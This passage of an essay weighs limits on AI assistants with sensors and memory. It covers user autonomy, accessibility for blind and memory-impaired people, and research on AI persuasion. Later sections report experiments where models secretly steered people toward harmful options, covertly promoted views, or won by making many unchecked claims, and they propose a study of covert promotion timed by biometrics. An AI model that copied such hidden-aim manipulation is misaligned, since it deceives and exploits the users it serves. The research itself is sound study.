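The assistant could start by asking Ana which way she leans and why. If she types that she would stay because of the money, she has a view that the advice can confirm or change, and she can tell later whether a reason persuaded her or only a confident tone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, classes questions such as "What matters most to you here?" as redirecting users to their own values. It has a separate category for replies that leave the decision to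 the user, such as "This is ultimately your decision to make". A company can easily add that sentence to every answer, but it may do little to protect users' judgement.

The assistant could then offer reasons and options before any verdict. It tells Ana that the new job pays $6,000 less, saves about seven hours of travel a week and frees one day. It adds that she could ask her present employer for a four-day week, which had not occurred to her. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, 2026) recommends a similar approach to exercise, in which an agent offers "a few low-effort options for today" instead of ordering the user to walk. The assistant can still reveal its preference through the order of the options and how warmly it describes them. But Ana can check a reason and argue with it, which she cannot do with a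 bare verdict.

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. Checking each recommendation takes effort, so people may decide once that they trust an adviser and then accept whatever it recommends. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt that habit. Designers can require users to commit to an answer first, impose a delay, or hide the advice until users ask for it. Ana's assistant might hold its recommendation until Monday evening, then keep the "Accept offer" button inactive until she has written down the best reason to refuse. If she writes that the firm might fail within a year, she has found something to ask the firm about. If she types "none" to get past the box, the step has annoyed her without making her think.

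*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, which means following advice when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have done better. The advice Ana gets is right, so making her hesitate cannot improve this decision. The hesitation is worthwhile only if deciding for herself has value in itself, or if the practice helps her catch a mistake later.

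The assistant could also help Ana less as her skill grows. She will change jobs too rarely to get much practice at the decision itself, but she could learn parts of it, such as reading a contract. The assistant might explain every clause of the first contract, ask her to find the risky clauses in the second, and stay quiet about the third unless she misses something serious. Chatbots were poor at this in 2025. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models with simulated students who asked for guidance without the answer. The typical reply explained everything and gave the answer anyway. Adjusting help to Ana's skill would also reduce her privacy, because the assistant must keep a record of what she can and cannot do.

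The earring took over by volunteering advice on more and more subjects. A limit on unasked advice might let Ana's assistant remind her of the deadline or mention the four-day option, but not recommend a job until she asks. A ban on unasked information would go too far, since she cannot ask about an option she has never heard of. Lee and colleagues also list stopping rules among the things designers should settle. Under such a rule, the assistant would drop the subject once Ana had decided.

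With a reliance setting, Ana would choose how much help she wants in each part of her life. She might let the assistant handle insurance forms, but have it give its reasons before advising her on money and ask for her view before advising her on work or family. One of Alexander's readers imagined glasses with a similar setting. At a low level, they would only protect the wearer from the tricks that work best on her, and at higher levels they would make good choices look increasingly attractive. The reader worried that people could judge the glasses only by putting them on and looking in a mirror. Ana might likewise raise her setting a little each month, always for a good reason, and end up like the earring's wearers. A week's delay before each increase would give her time to reconsider, but it would not prevent her from going ahead.

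### Who should choose the limits

These measures are easiest to defend when users choose them. If Ana tells the assistant to withhold its verdict, the extra effort of deciding serves her own aim. But people who have lost the habit of making their own decisions are unlikely to choose measures that would restore it.

Providers can reach those people through defaults. In 2025 OpenAI announced in *Optimizing ChatGPT* that when a user asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The company also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

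Companies' models differed widely in how far they left important decisions to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models with simulated users who asked them to make life decisions, such as whether to quit a job, argued that the model should decide, and promised to act on its reply. Models that did more to leave the decision with the user scored higher. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. Companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold. The differences still show that a provider cannot avoid having a policy on such requests, because giving everyone a straight answer is also a policy.

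Developers have good reason to heed Sturgeon and colleagues' warning not to treat the scores as targets. If a company's assistant refuses to give Ana a verdict she has asked for, and she can't turn the refusal off, the company is as paternalistic as one whose assistant won't order her cigarettes. The company can avoid this by making the refusal a default that she can change.

The state has an even weaker case for imposing friction on adults, since legislators cannot know which decisions Ana wants to make herself. Children are different, and Gabriel and colleagues distinguish soft safeguards, such as notices to adults after long use, from hard ones, such as time limits parents can set. Some laws already require break reminders. For adults, a law could instead require companies to offer a reliance setting and give notice before withdrawing a service people depend on.

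### Does friction punish people who need help?

Friction is hardest on people with little time or energy. Danaher cites research in which people short of money showed deficits of up to 15 IQ points in fluid intelligence, apparently because scarcity took up their attention. He suggests that AI assistants could reduce some of this mental load. Someone with ADHD may know what she wants to do but be unable to start. A commenter on *Sadly the Whispering Earring* observes that rich people already hire coaches and assistants for this kind of support. It would be unfair to add friction for everyone else who needs it.

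Much of the unfairness disappears if the friction applies only to choosing aims, not to carrying them out. Once Ana has decided to leave, making her write the resignation letter unaided achieves nothing. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which people delegate routine, reversible tasks almost completely but get more explanation or support when they are learning or making high-stakes decisions. Danaher would avoid AI help mainly where a task is valuable in itself, the damage to people's abilities is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight.

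High-stakes decisions often come in a crisis. A tenant who finds an eviction notice after a double shift, with a hearing the next morning, needs the assistant to tell her to attend and what to bring. Asking for her view first would be unkind, and she might lose the flat. An assistant that asks for the user's view by default should therefore skip that step whenever the matter is urgent or the user plainly asks for an answer. These exceptions make the default a weak protection, because a dependent user can ask for an answer every time. A stricter rule would protect more of those users, but it would delay the help that people like the tenant need.

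## The case against special limits

Opponents of special limits believe that safeguards would often harm the people they are meant to protect. For example, they think a compulsory pause for reflection would harm the tenant facing eviction. In their view, broad sensing and lasting memory already make many people more autonomous, and rules designed for a healthy office worker like Ana would take that autonomy away. They also argue that adults are entitled to trade privacy for help, and that the law should punish harmful conduct instead of restricting one kind of device.

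### What the devices let people do

A blind person with a letter from the bank can ask a neighbour to read it or have an AI assistant read it through a camera. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI image description. Of these users, 51 percent used it every day and 93 percent used it to read text. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a test in which 13 blind and low-vision people each tried six everyday tasks by asking questions about camera snapshots, and 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded. In *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, a blind marathon runner told CBS News that she gets more done with the glasses and feels "less tired at the end of the day".

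Camera glasses may also make walking safer for blind people. Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, had 29 blind students in India walk set routes with a white cane alone and with the cane plus glasses that announce obstacles. With the glasses, average collisions fell from 4.3 to 2.0 indoors and from 1.6 to 0.6 outdoors, although the students walked about a tenth more slowly. But the students apparently walked the indoor route with the cane alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. A separate yes-or-no measure of whether students hit an obstacle got worse outdoors, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in collisions. One author also works for a smart-glasses company.

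For people with memory loss, the usual alternatives rely on the ability they are losing. To write a reminder, someone has to notice that a remark matters, stop what she is doing and write it down correctly. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, point out that memory impairment affects the noticing first. London, Razin and colleagues, in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, make a similar point about voice assistants, which help only if users foresee what they will forget and plan around it. An assistant that may not speak first cannot remind its user of an appointment she has forgotten making. These problems are a strong argument against two popular limits, capture only on request and a ban on unasked advice.

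Some evidence suggests that continuous capture helps. SenseCam, an early wearable camera, takes pictures automatically. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data* describes a patient with amnesia whose long-term recall of events improved with its images, while a written diary helped only in the short term. *Usefulness of Wearable Cameras as a Tool to Enhance Chronic Disease Self-Management* found just one randomised trial, with 16 people who had brain injuries. Training in managing goals improved their cognitive skills more when they also viewed SenseCam images.

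Many people with memory problems say they want such devices. Burch, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, surveyed 26 residents with memory problems in an income-controlled apartment building in Baltimore. Twenty-four of them lived alone. All 26 said they would wear glasses that helped with memory, and they most often chose spoken reminders as the best function. Fourteen then tried three models for about an hour in total, and eleven preferred Meta's camera glasses. They liked being able to show the glasses a book instead of naming it. Participants also asked for face recognition, to avoid the embarrassment of forgetting their neighbours' names.

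A one-hour trial shows that people want the help, but it can't show whether they live independently for longer. The same team's earlier review, also titled *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, rated all 13 studies it covered as low in quality.

### Which functions the limits would remove

The limits would affect these functions differently.

| Function | What it needs | Limit that would remove it |
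|---|---|---|
| Reading a letter aloud | One image, on request | A ban on sending images to a server, if the device can't read them itself |
| Warning of an obstacle | A running camera, a few seconds of data | Capture only on request |
| Recalling a doctor's instructions | Continuous recording and a stored record | Capture only on request, or a very short expiry date |
| Naming a neighbour | Stored faces | A ban on face recognition |
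| Mentioning a forgotten appointment | A stored calendar and permission to speak first | A ban on unasked advice |

Blind users can therefore keep most of what they now use even if companies must delete the images immediately, and many would prefer immediate deletion. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 60 percent of the people who use image description, disabled or not, would rather have AI than a human read them a sensitive document if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 17 percent of disabled users would choose the AI, compared with 28 percent of other users. A rule against keeping images could increase the use of these tools by the people whom opponents of limits want to protect.

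People with memory loss have more to lose from rules on retention because they rely on the stored record. They may also need a fuller record than other people to catch mistakes. Jawaid and colleagues found that background noise raised the transcription error rate from 5.7 to as much as 10.6 percent, and that the software mostly substituted wrong words instead of leaving gaps. Someone who can't remember the conversation has no reason to doubt a fluent but mistaken transcript. The researchers' prototype returns each answer with the time and the passage it came from. A user can use the passage to catch a bad summary, but she would need the audio to catch a bad transcript, and strict data minimisation would delete the audio.

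Mistakes also reduce how much independence the tools provide. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 21 percent of blind and low-vision users said an AI description had contained an error that hurt them. One asked how to use a tube of ointment, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. Other errors are harder to notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an application built on GPT-4o. The participants rated it as trustworthy, yet 22 percent of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, including some about medication doses. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current products probably do better. These errors are a reason to improve accuracy and warn users, but a poor reason to take the camera away.

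Lawmakers could exempt disabled people from the limits, but an exemption might leave them without the cheap, ordinary-looking products they now use. NARIC's *Study Finds Growing Workplace Use of Smart Glasses and Generative AI* describes surveys of more than 300 workers with visual disabilities. The share using wearables at work rose from 5.4 percent in 2021 to 10.2 percent in 2024, and the researchers suggest that affordable mainstream glasses contributed to the increase. A special version for disabled people would probably cost more, and it would reveal that its wearer has a disability. One of Burch and colleagues' participants wanted the functions without "everyone knowing you're getting the help".

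The people around the wearer did not choose to be part of her memory aid, and her need for it does not override their interests. Few wearers seem to ask permission. In *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), a survey of 103 owners, 4 percent said they always tell others when they record. But the two interests conflict less than they seem to, because a device could recognise only neighbours who have agreed to it. This would meet the request from Baltimore without naming strangers in the street.

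### The right to make a bad bargain

Suppose Ana understands exactly what her pendant records and decides that a transcript of her doctor's advice is worth the loss of privacy. A regulator who forbids the pendant for her own good replaces her judgement with his. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's conduct to prevent harm to others, but not solely for the adult's own good.

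People weigh these goods differently, so a single rule is bound to override some people's preferences. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans who use AI. Among the disabled participants, 36 percent put protecting their privacy above the benefits of AI, as did 43 percent of the others. People also differ in how much mental exercise they want. One person who tested glasses for Burch and colleagues was reluctant to use them for memory, preferring to "remember in my head", while others in the building wanted the reminders.

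The paternalism objection does not apply to every limit, however. A rule against recording Ana's partner protects the partner rather than Ana. A ban on secret sponsorship does not override Ana's choice, because she never chose to receive sponsored advice. A protective default that she can change in a minute restricts her little. The objection is strongest against rules that forbid an adult to keep a memory she wants or that force her to write down her reasons before seeing advice.

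Mill allowed two exceptions that bear on assistants. He thought an official could stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill also held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. Ana's bargain is nothing like slavery because she can cancel her subscription, but it would come closer if the assistant gradually left her unable to reconsider it.

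The unsafe bridge is the better comparison for an opaque product. Experiments can test whether users understand what assistants remember, but even a careful user cannot consent to conclusions that nobody has yet drawn. London and colleagues expect that a truly proactive assistant for older people would need a detailed model of its user's goals and abilities, and note that it might project how fast her mind will decline. Someone who agreed to medication reminders has not knowingly agreed to that forecast. Opponents of special limits can reply that the remedy is to tell the user about the forecast and offer her a choice, as Mill would have done at the bridge.

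Consent is also weak when refusing has serious drawbacks. If Ana's employer expects everyone to bring an assistant to meetings, she can decline only by working at a disadvantage or finding another job. An older man may accept a camera because his daughter will otherwise insist on a care home. Respect for choice would support rules in such cases, such as a ban on making recording a condition of employment or a requirement that companies offer better terms. The survey participants who would use AI to read private documents only if nobody kept the images have made a clear choice, but they can act on it only if someone sells such a product and they can trust the seller's promise.

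Jawaid and colleagues found similar conditional consent in a survey of 50 people. Forty-six had at least slight privacy concerns about a system that stores conversations, and 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listens with consent, so at least 28 were both worried and open to the idea. Neither a ban nor an unrestricted product would address both their interest and their worry.

### Punish the misuse, not the glasses

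British restaurants have banned smart glasses, and people have petitioned Parliament to ban their sale. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that demands for new rules aimed at such devices are premature. Critics once raised similar concerns about cameras and then about camera phones, and a phone can film all day without a warning light. Laws on recording conversations already apply, whatever device someone uses.

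For the other problems, Ambrose would extend familiar remedies. Many states prohibit licence-plate covers that defeat toll cameras, and legislators could similarly ban accessories that block the recording light on smart glasses. Ambrose would address worries about data through a comprehensive federal privacy law covering all technologies.

One advantage of regulating conduct rather than devices is that it treats like cases alike. A law about smart glasses would not cover Ana's pendant, and makers could avoid it by moving the same microphone into an earring. A restaurant that bans the glasses also turns away a blind customer who uses them to read the menu, while the man at the next table may keep his phone. A rule against secretly filming other diners would apply to anyone who did so, with any device, and would let her keep using her glasses.

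But punishing misuse works only if someone discovers it, and people can't complain about a recording they never notice. More importantly, the main worries about assistants concern products that work as designed. Nobody is misusing anything when Ana's pendant saves a grumble as a plan, or when an assistant learns which tone of voice persuades her. Laws against secret filming by wearers do little about what a company does with a record that its customer agreed to.

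Ambrose has to rely on the general privacy law to answer that, so much depends on what the law contains and whether Congress passes it. A general law that required companies to delete data they no longer need would restrict assistants as much as a special rule would. The two sides would then disagree more about drafting than about how much freedom companies should have. If Congress passes nothing, opposing special rules means accepting whatever protection existing laws give.

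### When a relative holds the controls

Suppose Ana's mother, who is 74 and has mild memory loss, wears camera glasses that remind her to take her pills. Ana set up the glasses and knows the password. Her mother now depends less on Ana's visits, but Ana can see where her mother goes and change what the glasses tell her.

Families often need to be involved. Gelonch, Ribera and colleagues (2019), in *Acceptability of a lifelogging wearable camera in older adults*, asked nine people with mild cognitive impairment to wear a camera that took a picture every 30 seconds for a week. The participants collected 935 images a day on average and saw little risk to their privacy, rating it 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some said a caregiver's help with tasks such as connecting the camera was crucial to continuing. The people in Baltimore mostly lived alone, so they may have nobody to help, but they valued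 a function that would let loved ones locate them. Such monitoring can serve the wearer's own aims if she asked for it and can switch it off.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 older people with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe) who used AI for health questions, memory training, reminders or company. The researchers interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. One man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder and found that the system required a second person to approve the change with a face scan. Another participant's son decided which settings could be on. A third participant objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

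These complaints partly support the case against limits, because the restrictions were safeguards. One woman said that the extra steps, the involvement of other people and the restricted information had turned tasks she could do herself into a burden. Meng and colleagues cite the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. But while the systems gave users some independence, they also passed decisions to relatives and doctors, who tended to value the arrangement for its safety.

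People with severe impairment seldom appeared to object, but Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as approval. Some may have adapted, and others may no longer have been able to recognise or express a complaint. In several cases a caregiver compared the options, made the choice and told the person what to do. The evidence about these people also came from caregivers, who are poorly placed to report that caregivers have too much control. One man with moderate impairment, speaking for himself, said that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him.

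Asking Ana's mother to approve everything would not solve the problem. London and colleagues point out that constant requests for oversight can cancel the benefit of an assistant, since checking its work takes the same attention and memory that she is short of. They conclude that an assistant with such intimate access should act as a fiduciary for its user. If so, the strongest case for broad sensing and memory also requires the duty of loyalty, which is itself a special limit. That duty would have to cover instructions from Ana too, who may pay for the glasses and sincerely believe she knows best.

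Meng and colleagues would let users say how far they want relatives involved and mark the decisions they consider their own. Ana's mother might let Ana approve changes to her medication but keep control of her own reminders, outings and conversations. The researchers would also have the system relax its safeguards when a user shows sound judgement and tighten them when the user seems confused. To do that, it might track how quickly Ana's mother replies and how her habits change, so she would have to accept closer observation to gain more freedom to act. She would need to decide, while she still can, whether Ana may see the results.

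## Does knowing more about a person make an assistant better at steering them?

Critics of sensing and memory often assume that an assistant with a detailed record of Ana could steer her more easily than one without it. If so, deleting the record protects her from manipulation as well as from leaks. But if personal data adds little persuasive power, an assistant that knew almost nothing about her could sway her nearly as well. Rules on what it may promote, and how, would then protect her from manipulation better than limits on what it may sense or store. Limits on sensing would still keep her partner's words away from thieves and courts.

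### Six facts about an opponent

The best-known evidence that personal data helps an assistant persuade people comes from online debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, then a leading model, on propositions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

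People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than people who debated another person. Without the facts, the odds were 21.3 percent higher with GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. The same facts did not measurably help human opponents. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and almost the same result, 81.2 percent.

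Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 percent gives 1.812, and the matching probability is

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

or 64.4 percent. If GPT-4 and the human opponents had been evenly matched, each side would have been more persuasive in half of the comparisons that were not ties. GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of them, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported instead that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different and much larger claim. The same odds ratio also yields fewer points when the starting chance is low. If a message persuades 5 percent of people, multiplying the odds by 1.812 raises that to only 8.7 percent.

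These figures compare GPT-4 with people. For Ana, a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts is more useful. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the facts raised its odds by about half, which is like winning 60 contests in 100 instead of 50. This estimate is very imprecise because each of these groups had only about 150 debates.

### A small gain among larger ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personal data on a much larger scale and found a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

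The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with those details and nine more facts, such as age and party. For a third group, a program used all this information to pick the most promising of at least twelve possible replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did, and none of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment.

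| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |

One likely reason for the small gain is that a chatbot without a profile can still find out what someone thinks by talking to them. Another is that much of what persuades one person about a tax or a border policy also persuades others. The program that picked replies needed no personal data to add 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, though it added only about 0.6 to commercial ones. It used only what it had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations. Rosenberg's proposed ban on influence loops would not obviously cover such a program,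 because it learns what works on people in general before Ana starts using it.

Smaller studies of tailored messages have had mixed results. In the debates in *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalised its arguments did worse than a simple one, but a system that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics did better. Matz and others found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones (discussed in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026).

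Tailoring can also backfire. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans six charity appeals and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. Human writers or a language model had tailored some of the appeals to an age group, gender, political leaning and level of religiosity. Tailoring to the right reader helped in the second experiment, with 642 people. In the first, with 658, it didn't help, and appeals tailored to the wrong reader did worse. An assistant with an outdated or mistaken record of Ana might therefore persuade her less than one with no record.

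### Out-arguing experts without knowing the listener

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, with cash prizes for the best. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI, which was instructed to supply information, moved it by about 13.

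The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned for coaching, and its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Among both human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and true claims had no clear advantage over false ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

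The same team then had AI compete with canvassers for real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

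Limiting the length of unrequested suggestions would probably reduce an advantage that comes from making many claims, while deleting Ana's records would do little. Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

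### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

In most of these experiments, people were paid to talk with a stranger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. People who already used another AI brought a document in which that AI described their preferences, and everyone had four weeks to get used to the new chatbot before the experiment began.

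For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the argument fit naturally into the conversation. Two other groups used the chatbot without instructions to persuade them. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

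The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject come up. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect over time. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to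 persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about hidden political messages in a chatbot that waits for questions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of personal data, because the chatbots in every group had the same access to it. They are less reassuring about assistants that start conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. Within three weeks the share had risen to 60 percent, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 11 weeks longer. An assistant that can message Ana about basic income or a sleep supplement doesn't have to wait for her to raise a related topic.

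A seller would also have more opportunities than a campaigner, since everyday money and work came up in 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform and abortion came up in 0.04 percent.

### Advice from a model that remembers

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did vary what a model knew, and on a more personal subject. They had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long survey about the participant's life and personality. For the third, it started afresh each day.

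Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model over the days, but neither memory nor the profile increased the effect. Personalisation also did not make people more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a task about new uses for a household object. People whose model had memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but that result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

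After the first day, both groups with personalised models were less inclined to follow the advice than the group whose model was not personalised. The model with memory had no stored information to use yet, so its instructions to personalise, rather than any information about them, may have put people off. This reluctance faded over the following days, especially among people whose model had the survey profile.

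Memory may have had an indirect effect by encouraging people to disclose more. People in every group revealed more personal details from day to day, and the increase was fastest with the model that had memory. If longer studies find the same, memory could help a company collect material for later persuasion even if it adds little persuasive power at first. But the advice in this experiment was meant to be good, and nobody had told the model to push people towards a particular choice. The experiment therefore shows how receptive people were to a model that had information about them, but it didn't test how well such a model could exploit them.

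### When the assistant has a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave a model an incentive. Their 233 participants considered imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or imaginary problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each case, they rated one good option and three harmful ones, discussed them with GPT-4o, and rated them again.

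One group of participants talked to a helpful version of GPT-4o. Two other groups talked to manipulative versions that secretly earned points for steering people to a harmful option, and one of these versions also had a list of psychological tactics. With emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases after talking to either manipulative version, compared with 13 percent after the helpful one. With purchases, the rate was about 60 percent for the manipulative versions and either 28 or 36 percent for the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). Most participants still described the manipulative versions as helpful.

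All three versions of the assistant had the participant's personality scores, so personal data cannot explain the difference between them. The difference came from the hidden aim, and adding the list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful choices. The choices were imaginary, though, and people may be more careful with their own money and friends.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included real bonuses and had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro secretly promoted one side of a public policy issue, an investment decision or a choice between two invented supplements. Instead of talking to the model, some participants read cards that favoured one side.

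In the policy conversations, instructing the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies that contained them from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but did not significantly increase the number of people it persuaded. In the investment conversations, the model changed more minds than the cards did, with or without those instructions. In the supplement conversations, only the model instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the cards. Without the instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A test of political persuasion in Britain may therefore be a poor guide to how easily an assistant could sell supplements in India.

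The book-buying experiment gives a hint that personal details help to sell things. Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots told to persuade often tied the sponsored book to something the reader had told them. Readers were 11.8 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used this technique more heavily. The technique may not have caused the difference, because the chatbots chose when to use it and readers who describe their tastes in detail may be easier to persuade anyway. The details also came from the current conversation, so a rule against long-term memory would not have removed them.

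A hidden aim made a large difference in several experiments, while stored personal facts usually made a small one. On this evidence, a duty of loyalty addresses a more important cause of manipulation than data minimisation does.

### What a few facts leave out

Six facts about Ana might include her age and how she votes. Her assistant also has records showing that she sleeps badly before performance reviews and hopes to run a race with her sister in June. No experiment covered here used anything close to years of such records. The DeepMind study came closest, with a long survey and five days of memory.

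Studies that use political topics may also underestimate how much personal data helps an assistant persuade someone. The strongest arguments for a basic income are probably much the same for Ana as for her neighbour, so access to her diary would add little. But whether she should leave her job depends almost entirely on facts about her. An assistant that had those facts could go beyond general advice and choose which of her own reasons to remind her of.

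The researchers also chose when the conversations took place. Participants set aside time to talk and mostly knew that they were taking part in a study. An assistant with access to Ana's watch could wait until she was tired or had just quarrelled with her partner. If she was less able to resist then, an ordinary argument might be enough. The experiments took place in text, and none used a participant's pulse, pupils or tone of voice to decide what to say or when.

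Personal data can also help a company choose whom to approach. Sabour and colleagues studied imaginary purchases and found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. This is a correlation in a small sample, but a seller who could identify those people could profit from the data even by sending them all the same message. An experiment that compares average effects across everyone would not measure this advantage.

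Trust is another gap. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Ana may come to treat her assistant more like a friend than a canvasser. In the eight-week experiment, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

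### An experiment on intimate records and timing

A better test would recruit people who had already used one assistant for at least a year. Each person's assistant would promote one of two equally good products, such as two meal kits at the same price, and the researchers would pick which one at random. Nobody would end up with a worse product, but the assistant would have a hidden aim. The researchers would also randomise three settings separately:

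- The assistant writes its suggestions using the full year of records, or using only six basic facts.
- It sends them when the user's pulse, sleep and calendar suggest that she will be receptive, or at random times of day.
- It changes its approach in response to her reactions, or keeps the same approach throughout.

All participants would get the same model and the same number of suggestions, of equal length. Otherwise an assistant with more records might give more or longer suggestions, and the researchers would mistake the effect of the extra text for the effect of knowing more about the person. The researchers would record which product each participant chose, whether they had noticed the promotion, and whether they kept their choice after learning about it.

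Suppose 60 percent of people chose the promoted product with a setting off and 65 percent with it on. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference. About 3,000 people could test all three settings, since each setting divides the same participants in half. For an effect of the same size, the researchers would need about 12,000 people to test whether two settings reinforce each other, such as whether timing works better with full records.

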